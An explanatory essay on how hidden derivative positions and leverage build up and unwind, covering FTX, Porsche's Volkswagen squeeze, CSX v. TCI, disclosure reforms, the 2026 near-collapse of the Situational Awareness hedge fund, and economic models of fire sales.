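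Cryptocurrency prices crashed in 2022, and Alameda's net worth fell from $40 billion to $10 billion. Prosecutors accused Bankman-Fried of taking more than $8 billion from FTX's customers to cover Alameda's deficits, according to the Washington Examiner's *Appeals court upholds fraud conviction of Sam Bankman-Fried*. He also spent customers' money on property, political donations and stakes in private companies, and falsified business records to hide the transfers.

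In early November 2022 the news site CoinDesk reported on Alameda's leaked balance sheet. A large share of the assets was FTT, a digital token that FTX had issued. If customers lost faith in FTX, the assets behind Alameda's debts would lose value too. Enron's Talon had the same weakness. Customers rushed to withdraw, FTX could not pay them all, and it filed for bankruptcy on 11 November.

A custody check would have found nothing wrong at Archegos, because its banks did hold the shares that hedged its swaps. At Madoff's firm, comparing one fund's statement with DTC's records was enough to reveal the problem. At FTX, an auditor would have needed to add up what the exchange owed all its customers and compare the total with the coins and cash it held. Checking only the assets could have been misleading, since an exchange may hold billions of dollars of coins and owe billions more than that. The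 auditor would not have needed to know what Alameda was trading or whether it was making money.

A jury convicted Bankman-Fried on all seven counts in 2023, and the judge sentenced him to 25 years the following March. On appeal, he argued that the judge had wrongly stopped him from telling jurors that FTX and Alameda were never completely insolvent and that their investments could have covered what the companies owed customers. One of those investments was a $500 million stake in the AI company Anthropic, which he said would eventually be worth between $1 billion and $1.4 billion, according to Courthouse News' *Second Circuit denies Sam Bankman-Fried's bid to overturn FTX crypto fraud conviction*.

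The federal appeals court in New York rejected Sam Bankman-Fried's appeal on 12 June 2026 and upheld an order to forfeit $11 billion, while acknowledging that many victims might get all their money back. White explains in *Second Circuit rejects Sam Bankman-Fried's appeal* that the court relied partly on *Kousisis v. United States*, a 2025 Supreme Court decision. Under that decision, someone who lies about something important to get another person's money commits fraud even without intending to cause a loss, so later gains on the investments were irrelevant.

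The Anthropic stake helped pay customers back. But FTX had told customers that their money was safe and that they could withdraw it, and it could not turn a stake in a private company into cash during a week of mass withdrawals. If the stake had become worthless, customers would have borne the loss on an investment they had never agreed to make.

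## Hidden stakes built to win control of companies

Someone who wants to take over a listed company has an ordinary commercial reason for secrecy, because other shareholders ask for a higher price once they know that a buyer needs their shares. Such a buyer can prepare a takeover before the market knows about it by using contracts similar to those of Archegos, which did not itself seek control of the companies it bet on.

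Suppose a buyer takes out swaps on 15% of a company at €50 a share, spread over four banks. The banks buy the shares as hedges, and the buyer has no votes. A year later the shares are at €70 and the swaps end. The banks pay the buyer €20 a share and no longer have any reason to own the stake. The buyer can now purchase those shares at €70, which is a net €50 each before interest and fees. This can happen without any advance promise from the banks, because they want to sell a large block without pushing the price down and their client is the obvious customer. The buyer still runs some risk, because a bank might sell to someone else or might have hedged without buying shares.

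The law professors Hu and Black (2006), in *Empty Voting and Hidden (Morphable) Ownership*, use "hidden (morphable) ownership" for cases where an investor has more economic exposure than votes but can in practice get the votes when needed. They call the reverse, having more votes than exposure, "empty voting". For example, a fund that owns 5% of a company but has a larger bet against its shares would profit from voting for a decision that lowers the share price. Disclosure rules based on votes miss hidden ownership and can mislead about empty voting. Hu and Hamermesh (2024), in *The Shareholder Franchise, Transformative Investor Changes, and Motivational Misalignments*, argue that empty voting has become increasingly common among institutional investors.

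### Porsche and Volkswagen

In July 2005 a committee of the Porsche and Piëch families, who held all of Porsche's voting shares, secretly decided to acquire 80% of Volkswagen's ordinary shares. The German state of Lower Saxony held the other 20%. *Market Efficiency and Limits to Arbitrage* (Allen, Haas and colleagues, 2020) reconstructs what followed, largely from the records of a later criminal case.

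Two months after the resolution, Porsche announced that it wanted about 20% of Volkswagen. In March 2008 its board backed raising the stake to more than 50%, and a week later Porsche denied press reports that it was aiming for 75%. By then its shares and options covered more than 61% of Volkswagen's ordinary shares, and by late July more than 72%.

The options were contracts with Maple Bank, the German arm of a Canadian financial group. Porsche bought calls, which paid it cash if Volkswagen's shares rose above a set price, and sold puts at the same price, which obliged it to pay if they fell below. If the set price is €100 and the shares rise to €150, Porsche receives €50 per share. If they fall to €60, it pays €40. Porsche would gain or lose the same amounts if it had bought the shares at €100, but the options carried no votes, and many people believed that German law did not require Porsche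 to report them.

Maple hedged by buying Volkswagen shares, then exchanged them for contracts with other banks to avoid disclosing a large holding. No bank reported owning 5% or more. Porsche knew the whole position, Maple knew the options it had sold, and each of the other banks knew only its own part.

Porsche also sold puts on a further 20% of the ordinary shares without buying matching calls. The puts brought in cash immediately, but Porsche would have to pay out on more than half of Volkswagen's ordinary shares if the price fell far enough. While the price was rising, its Volkswagen options earned Porsche €6.83 billion in its 2007/08 business year, out of a group profit of €8.6 billion, according to Risk.net's *Porsche makes a further €6.84bn on VW options*.

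Between 17 and 24 October 2008, Volkswagen's ordinary shares fell 41%. Allen and colleagues estimate that Porsche lost €15.7 billion on the options that week, nearly as much as the €16.85 billion book value of its equity. Most of the loss was still unrealised, but many of the contracts were due to be settled at the end of the month, and Porsche had already paid €2.6 billion on the Friday.

Porsche disclosed its position on Sunday 26 October in a statement titled *Porsche heads for domination agreement* (2008). The first two rows below come from that statement. The second row assumes that the banks held one share for every option.

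| Holder | Volkswagen ordinary shares |
|---|---|
| Porsche, as shares | 42.6% |
| Banks, as hedges for Porsche's cash-settled options | 31.5% |
| Lower Saxony | 20.3% |
| Everyone else | 5.6% |

Porsche had last disclosed its Volkswagen stake in September, at 35.14%. With Lower Saxony's share, that appeared to leave about 45% of the company with other investors. Short sellers, who borrow shares, sell them and must later buy them back, had bet against about 13% of the ordinary shares. They now learned that only 5.6% was free to trade, and index funds held some of that.

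Volkswagen had closed on Friday at about €211. It opened on Monday at €350 and on Tuesday passed €1,005, which briefly made it the most valuable listed company in the world. On Wednesday Porsche said it would settle options on up to 5% of the ordinary shares. The banks could then sell the shares they had held as hedges, which nearly doubled the number available. The price closed at €512 that day and was €250 by the end of the year.

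Allen and colleagues estimate that the short sellers lost more than €20 billion and that Porsche made at least €6 billion. The losers included Greenlight Capital, SAC Capital and Bill Hwang's earlier fund, Tiger Asia, according to the Kellogg School of Management.

Porsche said it made the announcement because it had found far more short positions than it expected and wanted to let short sellers close them "without rush". Allen and colleagues argue that Porsche set off the squeeze deliberately to avoid insolvency. The timing fits their account, and so does the content of the statement, which described the options as protection against price risks but left out the puts and the margin calls Porsche was facing. Readers could easily have thought that a lower share price would suit Porsche. But the holdings it disclosed were real, and short sellers would have been in trouble whenever they found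 out about them, so the previous three years of secrecy did more to create the squeeze than the wording of the statement.

### How Porsche became part of Volkswagen

Porsche went on buying and held 50.76% of Volkswagen's ordinary shares by 5 January 2009. But Volkswagen's share price was falling, Porsche's car sales were down, and a €10 billion loan was due on 24 March. Porsche considered selling options to raise cash. If it had closed many of them, the banks would have sold their hedges, pushing Volkswagen's share price down further. That would have made Porsche's remaining calls worth less and its puts more expensive.

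A group of 15 banks refinanced the loan at the deadline. Porsche still needed money, and in June the German state development bank refused it another €1.75 billion. Qatar invested in August and took a 10% stake. Volkswagen then bought 49.9% of Porsche's car business in December 2009 and the rest in 2012.

But the families' holding company, Porsche SE, kept its Volkswagen shares. In 2021 it had about 53.3% of the votes, according to *Urteil vom 30. September 2025* (2025), a ruling in another case by the Bundesgerichtshof, Germany's highest civil court. So the families lost direct ownership of their sports-car business but gained a majority of the votes in the much larger company. They did not get the domination agreement they had wanted in 2008, a contract that lets a parent company direct a subsidiary. Such a contract needs 75% of the votes cast at a shareholder meeting, and a special law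 on Volkswagen let Lower Saxony block major decisions with its 20%. Porsche had expected the European Union to strike that law down, but the EU's top court upheld a revised version in 2013.

### The court cases

Stuttgart prosecutors charged Porsche's former chief executive, Wendelin Wiedeking, and its former finance chief, Holger Härter, with market manipulation. Judge Frank Maurer acquitted both in March 2016, a serious setback for hedge funds seeking damages (Fortune, 2016). According to Porsche SE (2016), the court found that six statements made between 10 March and 26 October 2008 were neither false nor misleading, and that nobody had proved they moved Volkswagen's share price. Prosecutors withdrew their appeal that July. In a separate case in 2013, a court had convicted Härter of credit fraud over the refinancing of a loan.

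Investors did no better in the civil courts. A Stuttgart appeal court rejected a €1.2 billion claim by 19 American hedge funds because they could not show that Porsche had acted "deliberately and contrary to honest practices", according to DW's *Porsche wins over hedge funds* (2015). A federal court in New York dismissed suits by 46 funds seeking more than $2.5 billion. In September 2022 a court in Celle rejected the arguments behind another €5.4 billion of claims and held that Porsche's statements about its stake had been accurate, according to Porsche SE (2022). The plaintiffs could still appeal.

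Allen and colleagues see these outcomes as a failure of enforcement. They note that only 21 of the 647 market-manipulation investigations the German regulator BaFin opened from 2016 to 2018 ended in conviction after a full trial. A low conviction rate might equally mean that many of the cases were weak. Their account of Porsche also relies heavily on the indictment, which the judge did not accept as proof of manipulation. The sizes of the positions come from company records that prosecutors seized, so they are more reliable than the inferences about motive. Weak enforcement is also only part of the explanation, because if the law did not require Porsche to report cash-settled options, better enforcement would not have revealed them.

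### Schaeffler and CSX

A few months before the Volkswagen squeeze, the Schaeffler Group, a family-owned German maker of bearings, announced that it had built up a stake of almost 36% in Continental, a much larger supplier of tyres and car parts. This included cash-settled derivatives covering about 28% of Continental's shares. BaFin investigated and concluded that Schaeffler had not been required to disclose the derivatives. Schaeffler then made a public offer for Continental, which allowed the banks on the other side of the derivatives to sell it the shares they held as hedges. Share prices collapsed that autumn before the deal was complete, so far more shareholders accepted the offer than Schaeffler had planned for, which left it with very large debts.

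An American court took a stricter view of a similar arrangement. The British hedge fund TCI wanted to change how the US railway CSX was run. It had swaps on about 14% of the shares, divided among eight banks so that none would hold more than 5% as a hedge. CSX sued, and in June 2008 Judge Lewis Kaplan ruled in *CSX v. TCI* that the fund had used the swaps to evade the disclosure rules, so he treated it as the beneficial owner of the banks' shares. He thought TCI knew that the banks would almost certainly hedge by buying CSX stock.

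But Kaplan did not stop TCI from voting the shares it owned directly, and TCI and its allies won four seats on the board. The appeals court gave its full opinion in 2011, but its judges could not agree on whether such swaps counted as ownership. The case served as a warning to American investors about schemes to evade disclosure, but it set no general rule.

### New disclosure rules in Europe

European regulators closed much of the gap by counting economic exposure as well as votes. From June 2009, Britain required investors to count cash-settled contracts toward its 3% disclosure threshold. Germany began requiring disclosure of such contracts in February 2012. A 2013 EU directive then required all member states to count any instrument with an economic effect similar to holding shares, even one settled only in cash, together with the investor's ordinary holdings.

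Under these rules Porsche would have had to report its options as it acquired them, and Volkswagen's short sellers would have known years earlier how few shares might be left to buy. But the rules don't require an investor to disclose its plans for the position, so an outsider might still struggle to tell a planned takeover from a large bet.

### The American reform of 2023

In 2022, the SEC proposed a similar change that would have treated some holders of cash-settled derivatives as owners of the underlying shares, but it left this out of the final rules of October 2023, according to McDermott Will & Schulte's *Final SEC Rules Amending Schedule 13G and 13D Beneficial Ownership Reporting* (2023). The main change in the final rules was to cut the Schedule 13D deadline from ten calendar days to five business days. Someone who crosses the threshold on a Monday has until the following Monday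 to file, rather than the Thursday after that.

The SEC issued guidance on derivatives instead. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the holder of a cash-settled option, for example, may count as a beneficial owner if the contract gives the holder power over the shares or a right to acquire them, or is part of a scheme to evade reporting. *More on Section 13(d) Reform* (2023) explains that similar guidance from 2011 already covered swaps on a single company's shares. Under either set of guidance, a buyer would not automatically count as a beneficial owner just for expecting the bank to have shares for sale when the contract ends.

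Morgan Lewis' *SEC Amends Rules for Reporting Beneficial Ownership on Schedules 13D and 13G* (2023) notes that the SEC also made explicit that anyone filing Schedule 13D must describe any cash-settled derivatives they hold on the company's shares. But this applies only to investors who already have to file, so an investor that stops just short of the 5% filing threshold, as Archegos did, may still be able to keep its swaps private.

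### The case for letting activists buy quietly

Activist investors buy a stake in a company they think is badly run and press it to change. They object to early disclosure because they pay the whole cost of a campaign but receive only part of the benefit. Suppose a campaign would cost $4.5 million and raise the value of a $1 billion company by 7%, or $70 million. An activist with 8% of the shares would gain $5.6 million, enough to justify the campaign. An activist with 5% would gain only $3.5 million and so wouldn't campaign, and the other shareholders would miss out on a $66.5 million gain. If disclosure pushes up the price before activists have finished buying, fewer campaigns will be worthwhile.

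The 7% is realistic. *Hedge Fund Activism, Corporate Governance, and Firm Performance* (Brav, Jiang, Partnoy and Thomas, 2008) found that target companies' shares beat the market by about that much in the weeks around the announcement of an activist's stake. But some of the activist's profit comes from people who sold just before the announcement and would have received a better price if they had known about the stake. In 2011 the law firm Wachtell Lipton, which often defends companies against activists, asked the SEC to cut the ten-day deadline to one day.

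A shorter deadline may hurt activists less than they fear. Bebchuk, Brav, Jackson and Jiang (2013), in *Pre-Disclosure Accumulations by Activist Investors*, found that the median activist hedge fund disclosed a stake of 6.3%. Trading was unusually heavy on the day a fund crossed 5% and on the next day, which suggests that funds did much of their remaining buying well before the deadline. Both studies used data from before the 2023 reform, so they can't show whether it has discouraged campaigns. They also provide little evidence about buyers like Porsche, whose combined position was more than ten times the size of a typical activist's stake. A rule that made investors disclose swaps only above 10%, for example, would not affect most of these campaigns but would have exposed Porsche, Schaeffler and TCI.

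## The near-collapse of Situational Awareness in 2026

The San Francisco hedge fund Situational Awareness took its name and strategy from an essay that anyone could read online, whereas Porsche kept its plan for Volkswagen secret for years. In July 2026 the fund lost about two-thirds of its value and had to sell most of its listed shares overnight to repay its banks. Nobody has accused it of wrongdoing, and no public evidence shows that it deliberately hid its positions or debts. No official account exists yet, so the details come mainly from press reports, many based on unnamed sources.

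### How large the fund was

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on AI safety at OpenAI until the company fired him in 2024. That June he published a 165-page essay predicting a race to build superintelligent AI and enormous spending on chips and power. He launched the fund the same year, with no experience of managing money. It bought shares in companies that supply memory chips, data centres and electricity to the AI industry, and it bet against software companies that it expected AI to displace. In the first half of 2026 it gained 439%, according to The Next Web's *The man who wrote the AI-boom bible just got margin-called*.

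The launch figure below also comes from The Next Web, the next two figures come from Fortune (2026), and the March 2026 figure comes from Valyu's newsletter *Situationally Unaware* (2026).

| Date | Reported size | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|
| Launch, 2024 | about $225 million | Investors' money |
| During 2025 | more than $1.5 billion | Investments Aschenbrenner controlled |
| End of 2025 | about $5.5 billion | US holdings in a quarterly filing |
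| 31 March 2026 | $13.7 billion | The same, with options counted at the value of the underlying shares |
| Early July 2026 | more than $30 billion, or $45 billion | Unclear |
| 30 July 2026 | about $10 billion | What the fund had left after the sale |

According to The Next Web's *The SEC has subpoenaed four banks over Situational Awareness*, the *New York Times* put the fund's peak size at more than $30 billion, plus tens of billions in borrowed money, while CNBC and the *Wall Street Journal* put it at $45 billion. The estimates may differ partly because the outlets counted different things. *How Leopold Aschenbrenner built a $45 billion AI hedge fund* (Son, 2026) described the $45 billion as assets, which could include borrowed money, while *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel* (Roytburg, 2026) called it capital, which would not.

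If the fund lost 67% in July and had about $10 billion left, it began the month with roughly $30 billion of capital, assuming investors neither added nor withdrew much. A 67% loss on $45 billion would have left about $15 billion.

The *Journal* also reported that the fund borrowed about $3 for every $1 of capital. At that leverage of 4, a 25% fall in its positions would wipe out its capital. Many of its shares fell much further. The data-centre company Nebius was down 48% from its peak, and the memory maker Sandisk lost 56% in barely a month. Leverage of 4 on $30 billion of capital would mean $120 billion of positions, as much as Archegos had the night before it defaulted, but press reports put the listed portfolio at only about $16 billion when the fund sold most of it. No published figure explains the gap, though the fund may have borrowed at that rate against only part of its holdings,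 or may have already sold a great deal by late July.

### The last week of July

AI shares fell in July as investors began to doubt that the industry's spending on infrastructure would pay off. Software shares rose, so the fund lost money on both sides of its bet. On 24 July Aschenbrenner told investors that the fund had "not been immune" but that this was one of the best times to buy since early 2025. In a postscript, he invited them to add money on 1 August.

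The fund sold shares to meet margin calls. These sales pushed down the prices of the shares it still owned, which led to further calls. Aschenbrenner later compared the process to a bank run, "vulnerability begetting more vulnerability".

By Wednesday 29 July he was trying to sell whatever he could. According to Roytburg, Bloomberg reported that he had approached the investment firms Sequoia and Greenoaks about buying private holdings, including $3.5 billion of the fund's stake in the AI company Anthropic. A spokesman for the fund told CNBC that reports of it trying to sell the stake were "not accurate".

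Citadel, a hedge fund firm with $71 billion in assets, had contacted the fund by that morning. Citadel's founder, Ken Griffin, and his senior staff spent the night studying the fund's positions and how easily they could sell them, according to Herbst-Bayliss, Saini and Sen of Reuters. The rival firm Millennium also bid.

Citadel completed the purchase before the market opened on Thursday. *Citadel Buys Situational Awareness’s Stock Portfolio After Big Losses in AI* (Zuckerman, Rudegeair and Gardizy, 2026) reports that it bought only the part of the listed portfolio that the fund had financed with borrowed money. The *Journal* later put the price at more than 10% below market value. On a $16 billion portfolio, that discount would have cost the fund at least $1.6 billion.

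Shares in the fund's portfolio rose that day after news of the sale broke, which suggests that forced selling, or fear of more to come, had pushed prices down further than doubts about AI alone would have. By late August, Citadel had shed about 80% of the risk it had taken on.

### After the sale

Investors who had been in the fund since January were still ahead, but anyone who joined on 1 July lost two-thirds of their money. For the January investors, a 439% gain turned $1 into $5.39, and a 67% loss then left $1.78, which fits Aschenbrenner's statement that the fund was up 80% for the year.

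The fund lost 65% after fees in the third quarter, leaving it up 88.5% for the year to September, according to Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel*. These results exclude another fall in AI shares in October. Anthropic, the fund's largest private holding, then listed on the stock market, which left about 70% of the fund's portfolio in listed shares.

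In July Aschenbrenner told investors that the fund had stopped borrowing to enlarge its bets. By mid-November the fund was managing more than $10 billion, and he was discussing new loans with banks and considering raising more money in 2027, according to Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch*. The fund had about 30 employees, up from the eight it disclosed in June, and was looking for a chief risk officer.

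### Jane Street's loss

The trading firm Jane Street, one of the fund's backers, lost about $15 billion in July, its first losing month in about a decade, according to *Jane Street lost $15 billion in its first down month* (Doherty, Natarajan and Benitez, 2026). The article's source attributed part of the loss to the firm's stake in Situational Awareness and to bad bets on Asian shares. Jane Street also invests directly in AI companies.

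Jane Street's stake in the fund is unlikely to explain the whole $15 billion. If the fund began July with $30 billion and lost 67%, its investors lost about $20 billion, so Jane Street would have had to own three-quarters of the fund for its share of the loss to reach $15 billion. Even if the fund had started with $45 billion, Jane Street would have needed to own half.

Jane Street said its stake was flat for the year, although the fund was up about 80%. This may be because the firm put in more money during 2026, shortly before the fall. It could absorb the loss, having made more than $40 billion in trading revenue so far that year. But any bank that lent to Jane Street was exposed to Situational Awareness, even if it had never dealt with the fund.

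### What outsiders could see

Aschenbrenner's essay and the fund's quarterly filings were public, and many people studied them for investment ideas. A regulatory filing named the fund's main banks, and in May the fund disclosed a multibillion-dollar stake in Nebius.

The fund's last quarterly filing before its near-collapse gave a misleading picture of what would happen if chip shares fell. It listed put options on about $8.5 billion of AI chip shares, according to Hedge Fund Alpha's *Leopold Aschenbrenner’s Q1 2026 13F*, so a reader might have expected the fund to profit from a slump in chipmakers. The newsletter writer Linas warned that such filings do not specify whether a fund has bought or sold the options listed but, like most readers, thought this fund had bought them. The SEC's rules support that reading because they exclude short positions from the form. Yet in July chip shares had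 their worst month since 2002 and the fund nearly failed. It may have sold the puts by then, or its other holdings may have lost far more than the puts gained.

The filings didn't show how much the fund had borrowed, its bets against software shares (unless it made them with options), or any swaps it may have used. They also left out shares listed only abroad, such as those of the Korean memory maker SK Hynix, one of the fund's main holdings. The filings were also out of date, since the list of what the fund owned on 30 June was not due until 14 August, two weeks after the sale to Citadel.

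Regulators may have known more. Unlike Archegos, Situational Awareness managed other people's money, and a registered adviser of its size would normally have to report its borrowing confidentially on Form PF. Neither the SEC nor the fund has disclosed what the fund reported.

### Whether rivals traded against it

According to Roytburg, the *Journal* reported that rival traders worked out what the fund owned and shorted those shares, betting that the fund would have to sell. If so, the filings and the well-known strategy would have helped them choose which shares to short.

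The analytics firm S3 Partners found no sign of widespread predatory trading, according to Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness losses driven by crowded AI trades, not short-seller attack*. During the year, the number of shares sold short rose 122% at T1 Energy and 98% at the data-centre operator Iren, but fell 10% at Sandisk and 7% at Applied Digital. The number at CoreWeave, another data-centre company, had fallen by about two-thirds from its June peak. S3 estimated that 30% to 40% of the short positions in CoreWeave and Core Scientific were hedges by investors who owned the companies' convertible bonds, which holders can exchange for shares. S3's founder, Bob Sloan, blamed the losses on the fund's leverage and its concentrated holdings in shares that many other funds also owned.

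S3's figures are evidence against a broad attack on everything the fund owned. They are weaker evidence about a few traders acting in the last days of July, because they mostly describe changes over months and cover only the holdings the fund had disclosed.

### What the banks knew

Valyu states that the fund had three prime brokers, that each saw the fund's whole listed portfolio, and that none lost money, but cites no source for the last two claims. According to several news reports, the fund repaid its lenders from the sale, so the banks may well have avoided losses, though no bank has publicly confirmed this. The claim that each bank saw the whole listed portfolio has no such support. The number of banks is also uncertain, since the SEC later subpoenaed four.

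Jefferies declined to become a prime broker to the fund because it was concerned about the fund's hedging arrangements, according to Hedgeweek. So a potential lender could learn enough to turn the business down, even if it didn't know the fund's total borrowing.

Goldman Sachs had a strong incentive to keep lending. It earned more than $200 million in fees from the fund in 2026, the most from any hedge fund client of its prime brokerage, according to Hedgeweek's *Goldman earned fees of over $200m from Situational Awareness*. On 15 July, two weeks before the sale, Sen reported for Reuters that Goldman's revenue from equity financing had risen 91% in a year. But nobody has shown that Goldman relaxed its terms for the fund, as Credit Suisse did for Archegos. Goldman kept the fund as a client after July, while JPMorgan stopped lending to it.

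### The official inquiries

In August the SEC subpoenaed Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan, Citigroup and Bank of America. It asked about the timing of the trades that led to margin calls and the banks' communications with the fund about its borrowing, according to Sen and Shetti of Reuters. Such requests do not mean that the SEC suspects the fund or the banks of wrongdoing. The fund promised to cooperate and said it expected regulators to look closely at any high-profile fund with a dramatic loss. Coverage up to late November reported no charges.

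In September the *Financial Times* reported that the Federal Reserve and the Bank of England were asking banks about their exposure to trading firms such as Jane Street and Citadel Securities, a market maker that Griffin co-founded. They wanted to know how much those exposures changed during the day and how the banks controlled them, according to Hedgeweek's *Fed and BoE tighten scrutiny of banks’ trading-firm exposures*. A bank that checks a client's borrowing only after the market closes can miss that the client had borrowed much more at midday.

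Outsiders would need the fund's total positions and borrowing for each day of June and July, broken down by bank and including any swaps and foreign shares, to judge whether wider disclosure would have helped. They would also need to know what the fund told each bank about its business with the others, how much margin each bank required, and whether any bank lost money. If the banks knew the total and lent anyway, more disclosure to them would probably have changed little. If each bank knew only its own share and would have lent less had it known the rest, the case would support wider reporting, at least to lenders or regulators.

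Fuller public disclosure of the fund's holdings might also have helped rivals trade against it. To assess that risk, investigators would have to publish who shorted the fund's main stock holdings in late July and whether those traders had relied on its filings. The SEC may already be collecting some of this material, but inquiries that end without charges often produce no public report.

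## Models of why hidden borrowing grows and then unwinds suddenly

Aschenbrenner compared his fund's losses in July 2026 to a bank run. Economists have modelled bank runs since the early 1980s and have since applied similar reasoning to funds that borrow against shares. Most of the cases so far raise the questions of why lenders who could have refused kept lending until the debt was dangerous, and why prices that had risen for months collapsed within days, often after fairly minor news.

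### Why lenders supply too much

Suppose a fund borrows from one bank and later borrows more from another. The second loan makes the first riskier without changing its terms. The second bank does not bear that extra risk, so it has no reason to charge for it. *Counterparty risk externality* (Acharya and Bisin, 2014) shows that this can produce too much debt even when every lender is rational and nobody lies.

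Their example uses insurance, which resembles a loan in that the seller receives money now and may have to pay later. The future has a 90% chance of being good and a 10% chance of being bad. In the good case, the buyers have 15 units of wealth and the sellers have none. In the bad case, the sellers have 10 units and the buyers have none, so the buyers want insurance. Each contract promises 1 unit in the bad case, so the sellers can honour at most 10 contracts. If they sell more, the buyers split the 10 units across all the contracts, and the sellers suffer a penalty on each contract, such as the cost of a messy bankruptcy.

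The buyers cannot see how many contracts the sellers have sold to others, so the price of a contract does not depend on that number. The result depends on the size of the penalty.

| Penalty per contract | Contracts sold | Payment on each contract | Price of each contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 or more | 10 | 1.00 | about 0.33 |
| 0.50 | 11 | 0.91 | 0.30 |
| 0.01 | 548 | 0.02 | less than 0.01 |

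The buyers expect the shortfall and pay less, so they end up no worse off. The sellers bear the cost. In the bad case, they suffer penalties worth about 5.5 units in both the second and third rows, and these penalties benefit no one. A seller who stopped at 10 contracts would avoid the penalties, but buyers who can't see its total won't pay it more for stopping there.

If buyers could see the total, they would pay less per contract as soon as sales passed 10. Selling more would then bring the sellers no extra money and would only add to their penalties. A position limit of 10 contracts would also prevent sales beyond 10. Acharya and Bisin favour a central clearing system that shows everyone's positions to the market. They find that collateral reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. Their real-world example is the insurer AIG, which had guaranteed so many mortgage investments by September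 2008 that each guarantee was worth much less than its holder had thought.

The model fits a client who splits a position among several banks, each of which prices only its own part. It explains Credit Suisse's dealings with Archegos less well, because the bank's margins were too low even for the part it could see.

### How a fund's buying raises its own returns

Investors tend to put money into funds that have done well. If a fund uses the new money to buy more of the shares it already owns, it pushes up their price. That looks like a good return and attracts more money. *Ponzi Funds* (van der Beck, Bouchaud and Villamaina, 2024), a study of 1,868 American exchange-traded funds (ETFs) from 2019 to 2024, calls such gains "self-inflated". The title is not literal, because early investors in these funds profit through market prices rather than direct payments from later ones.

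The effect is strongest in funds whose holdings are large compared with daily trading in those shares. One unnamed ETF quadrupled in price between March and August 2021 and then collapsed. Its positions were 20 times the daily trading volume of the shares it held, so whenever investors added 1% to the fund, it had to buy 20% of a day's volume. The study estimates the effect on a share's price by multiplying the share's usual daily movement by the square root of the fraction of the day's volume being traded. For a share that usually moves 3% a day, buying 20% of the volume would raise the price by about 1.3%.

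Among large, concentrated funds, self-inflated returns explained only 8% of the variation in returns over time. But investors chased these returns about as strongly as other returns, which suggests that they could not tell the two apart. About half of the initial price effect disappeared within 5 to 10 days. The study estimates the resulting transfer of wealth between investors at about $500 million a day.

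ETFs publish their holdings daily, so these investors misread returns they could have checked. A fund that uses swaps, as Archegos did, can keep the process going without new investors. The ETF results don't show how much this process matters for hedge funds. For example, nobody has published an estimate of how much of Situational Awareness's 439% gain came from its own buying.

In *A proposal for impact-adjusted valuation* (2012), Caccioli, Bouchaud and Farmer point out that a fund's buying raises the price of the assets it holds, which holds down its reported leverage and makes its debts look more manageable. This happened at Archegos.

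### Why competition rewards borrowing

Fund managers who borrow cautiously may lose clients to those who don't. *Leverage Causes Fat Tails and Clustered Volatility* (Thurner, Farmer and Geanakoplos, 2009) simulates a market with ten funds that start with equal wealth. All of them buy when the price is below a fixed estimate of the asset's value, but some buy much more than others at the same discount. Banks cap the funds' leverage at 20. Investors move their money towards the funds with the best recent results.

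In quiet periods the most aggressive funds earn the most and attract the most money, so average leverage in the market rises. Eventually a price fall pushes several funds over the leverage cap at once, and they all have to sell, which lowers the price further. Twice in one long simulation, a crash wiped out all but the two most cautious funds.

Investors who buy when prices are low normally steady a market, but a margin call can force them to sell just when they think the asset is cheapest. In a simulation of funds that invest this way, price changes roughly followed a bell curve when the funds could not borrow. Large falls were far more common when the funds could use leverage of up to 10. Banks made matters worse if they based the leverage limit on recent volatility, because they then allowed more borrowing in calm periods and cut it sharply in turbulent ones.

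The banks in this model can see each fund's leverage, so a crash can happen without anyone hiding anything. The build-up depends on investors who chase recent returns and on funds that never limit their borrowing out of fear of a crash. Real managers are probably more cautious, at least some of the time.

### How much a fund has to sell

Suppose a fund holds $100 billion of assets with leverage of 5, so it has $20 billion of its own capital and owes $80 billion. If prices fall by 5%, its assets are worth $95 billion and its capital drops to $15 billion. At the same leverage, that capital supports only $75 billion of assets, so the fund must sell $20 billion.

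More generally, let A be the fund's assets, L its target leverage and r the fall in price. Its capital drops from A/L to A/L − Ar. At leverage L, it can hold L times that amount, or A − LAr. It actually holds A − Ar, so it must sell the difference:

sales = A(L − 1)r

*Vulnerable Banks* (Greenwood, Landier and Thesmar, 2014) uses the same rule to model European banks during the debt crisis of 2010 and 2011. A fund that can find cash elsewhere needs to raise far less than one that has to sell assets. In the example, the fund could bring leverage back to 5 by using outside cash to repay 4 of debt, instead of selling 20 of assets. This may help explain why Archegos asked a bank to return spare margin, and why Aschenbrenner reportedly tried to sell private holdings.

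A forced sale that is large or fast enough to push the price down is a fire sale. Let k be the fraction by which the price falls for each unit sold. The first sale lowers the price by a further kA(L − 1)r, which forces a second sale, and so on. Each fall is kA(L − 1) times the one before it. If that number is below 1, the falls add up to:

total fall ≈ r / (1 − kA(L − 1))

If k is 0.1%, kA(L − 1) is 0.4, and the initial 5% fall grows to 8.3%. If k is 0.3%, kA(L − 1) is 1.2, so each fall is larger than the last and the total fall in the formula grows without limit. The table shows the total fall at different levels of leverage, with the same 100 of assets and the same initial 5% fall.

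| Leverage | k = 0.1% | k = 0.3% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.6% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 6.3% | 12.5% |
| 4 | 7.1% | 50% |
| 5 | 8.3% | no finite value |

In the last column, raising leverage from 2 to 3 makes a moderate difference, but raising it from 3 to 4 quadruples the fall. A lender who had seen the fund get through a shock at leverage of 3 could easily underestimate the danger at 4.

A lender who does not know A can make an even larger mistake. Suppose the fund with leverage of 5 divides its assets equally among five banks, and k is 0.3%. Each bank sees assets of 20, calculates kA(L − 1) as 0.24 and expects a total fall of 6.6%. Each bank has calculated correctly for the position it can see, but the figure for the whole fund is 1.2.

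The formula is an approximation because it keeps A at 100 in every round, although the fund shrinks as it sells. If the fund's assets are recalculated after each sale, and it gets the lower price for everything it sells, the total fall in the first case is 8.1% instead of 8.3%. In the second case, the falls add up to about 30% instead of continuing forever, because the fund runs out of assets. It ends with about 3 of its original 100 in assets and almost none of its capital. The formula also assumes that no new buyers arrive, and that the fund has no spare cash and sells as soon as it passes its target. If other funds hold the same shares and also have to sell, the price falls further.

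It also assumes that every unit sold has the same effect on the price. In orderly markets, the first units sold usually move the price the most. Caccioli and colleagues use the same square-root rule as the ETF study, and find that an indebted fund's leverage rises when it starts to sell, because the fall in the value of its remaining holdings raises leverage more than repaying debt lowers it.

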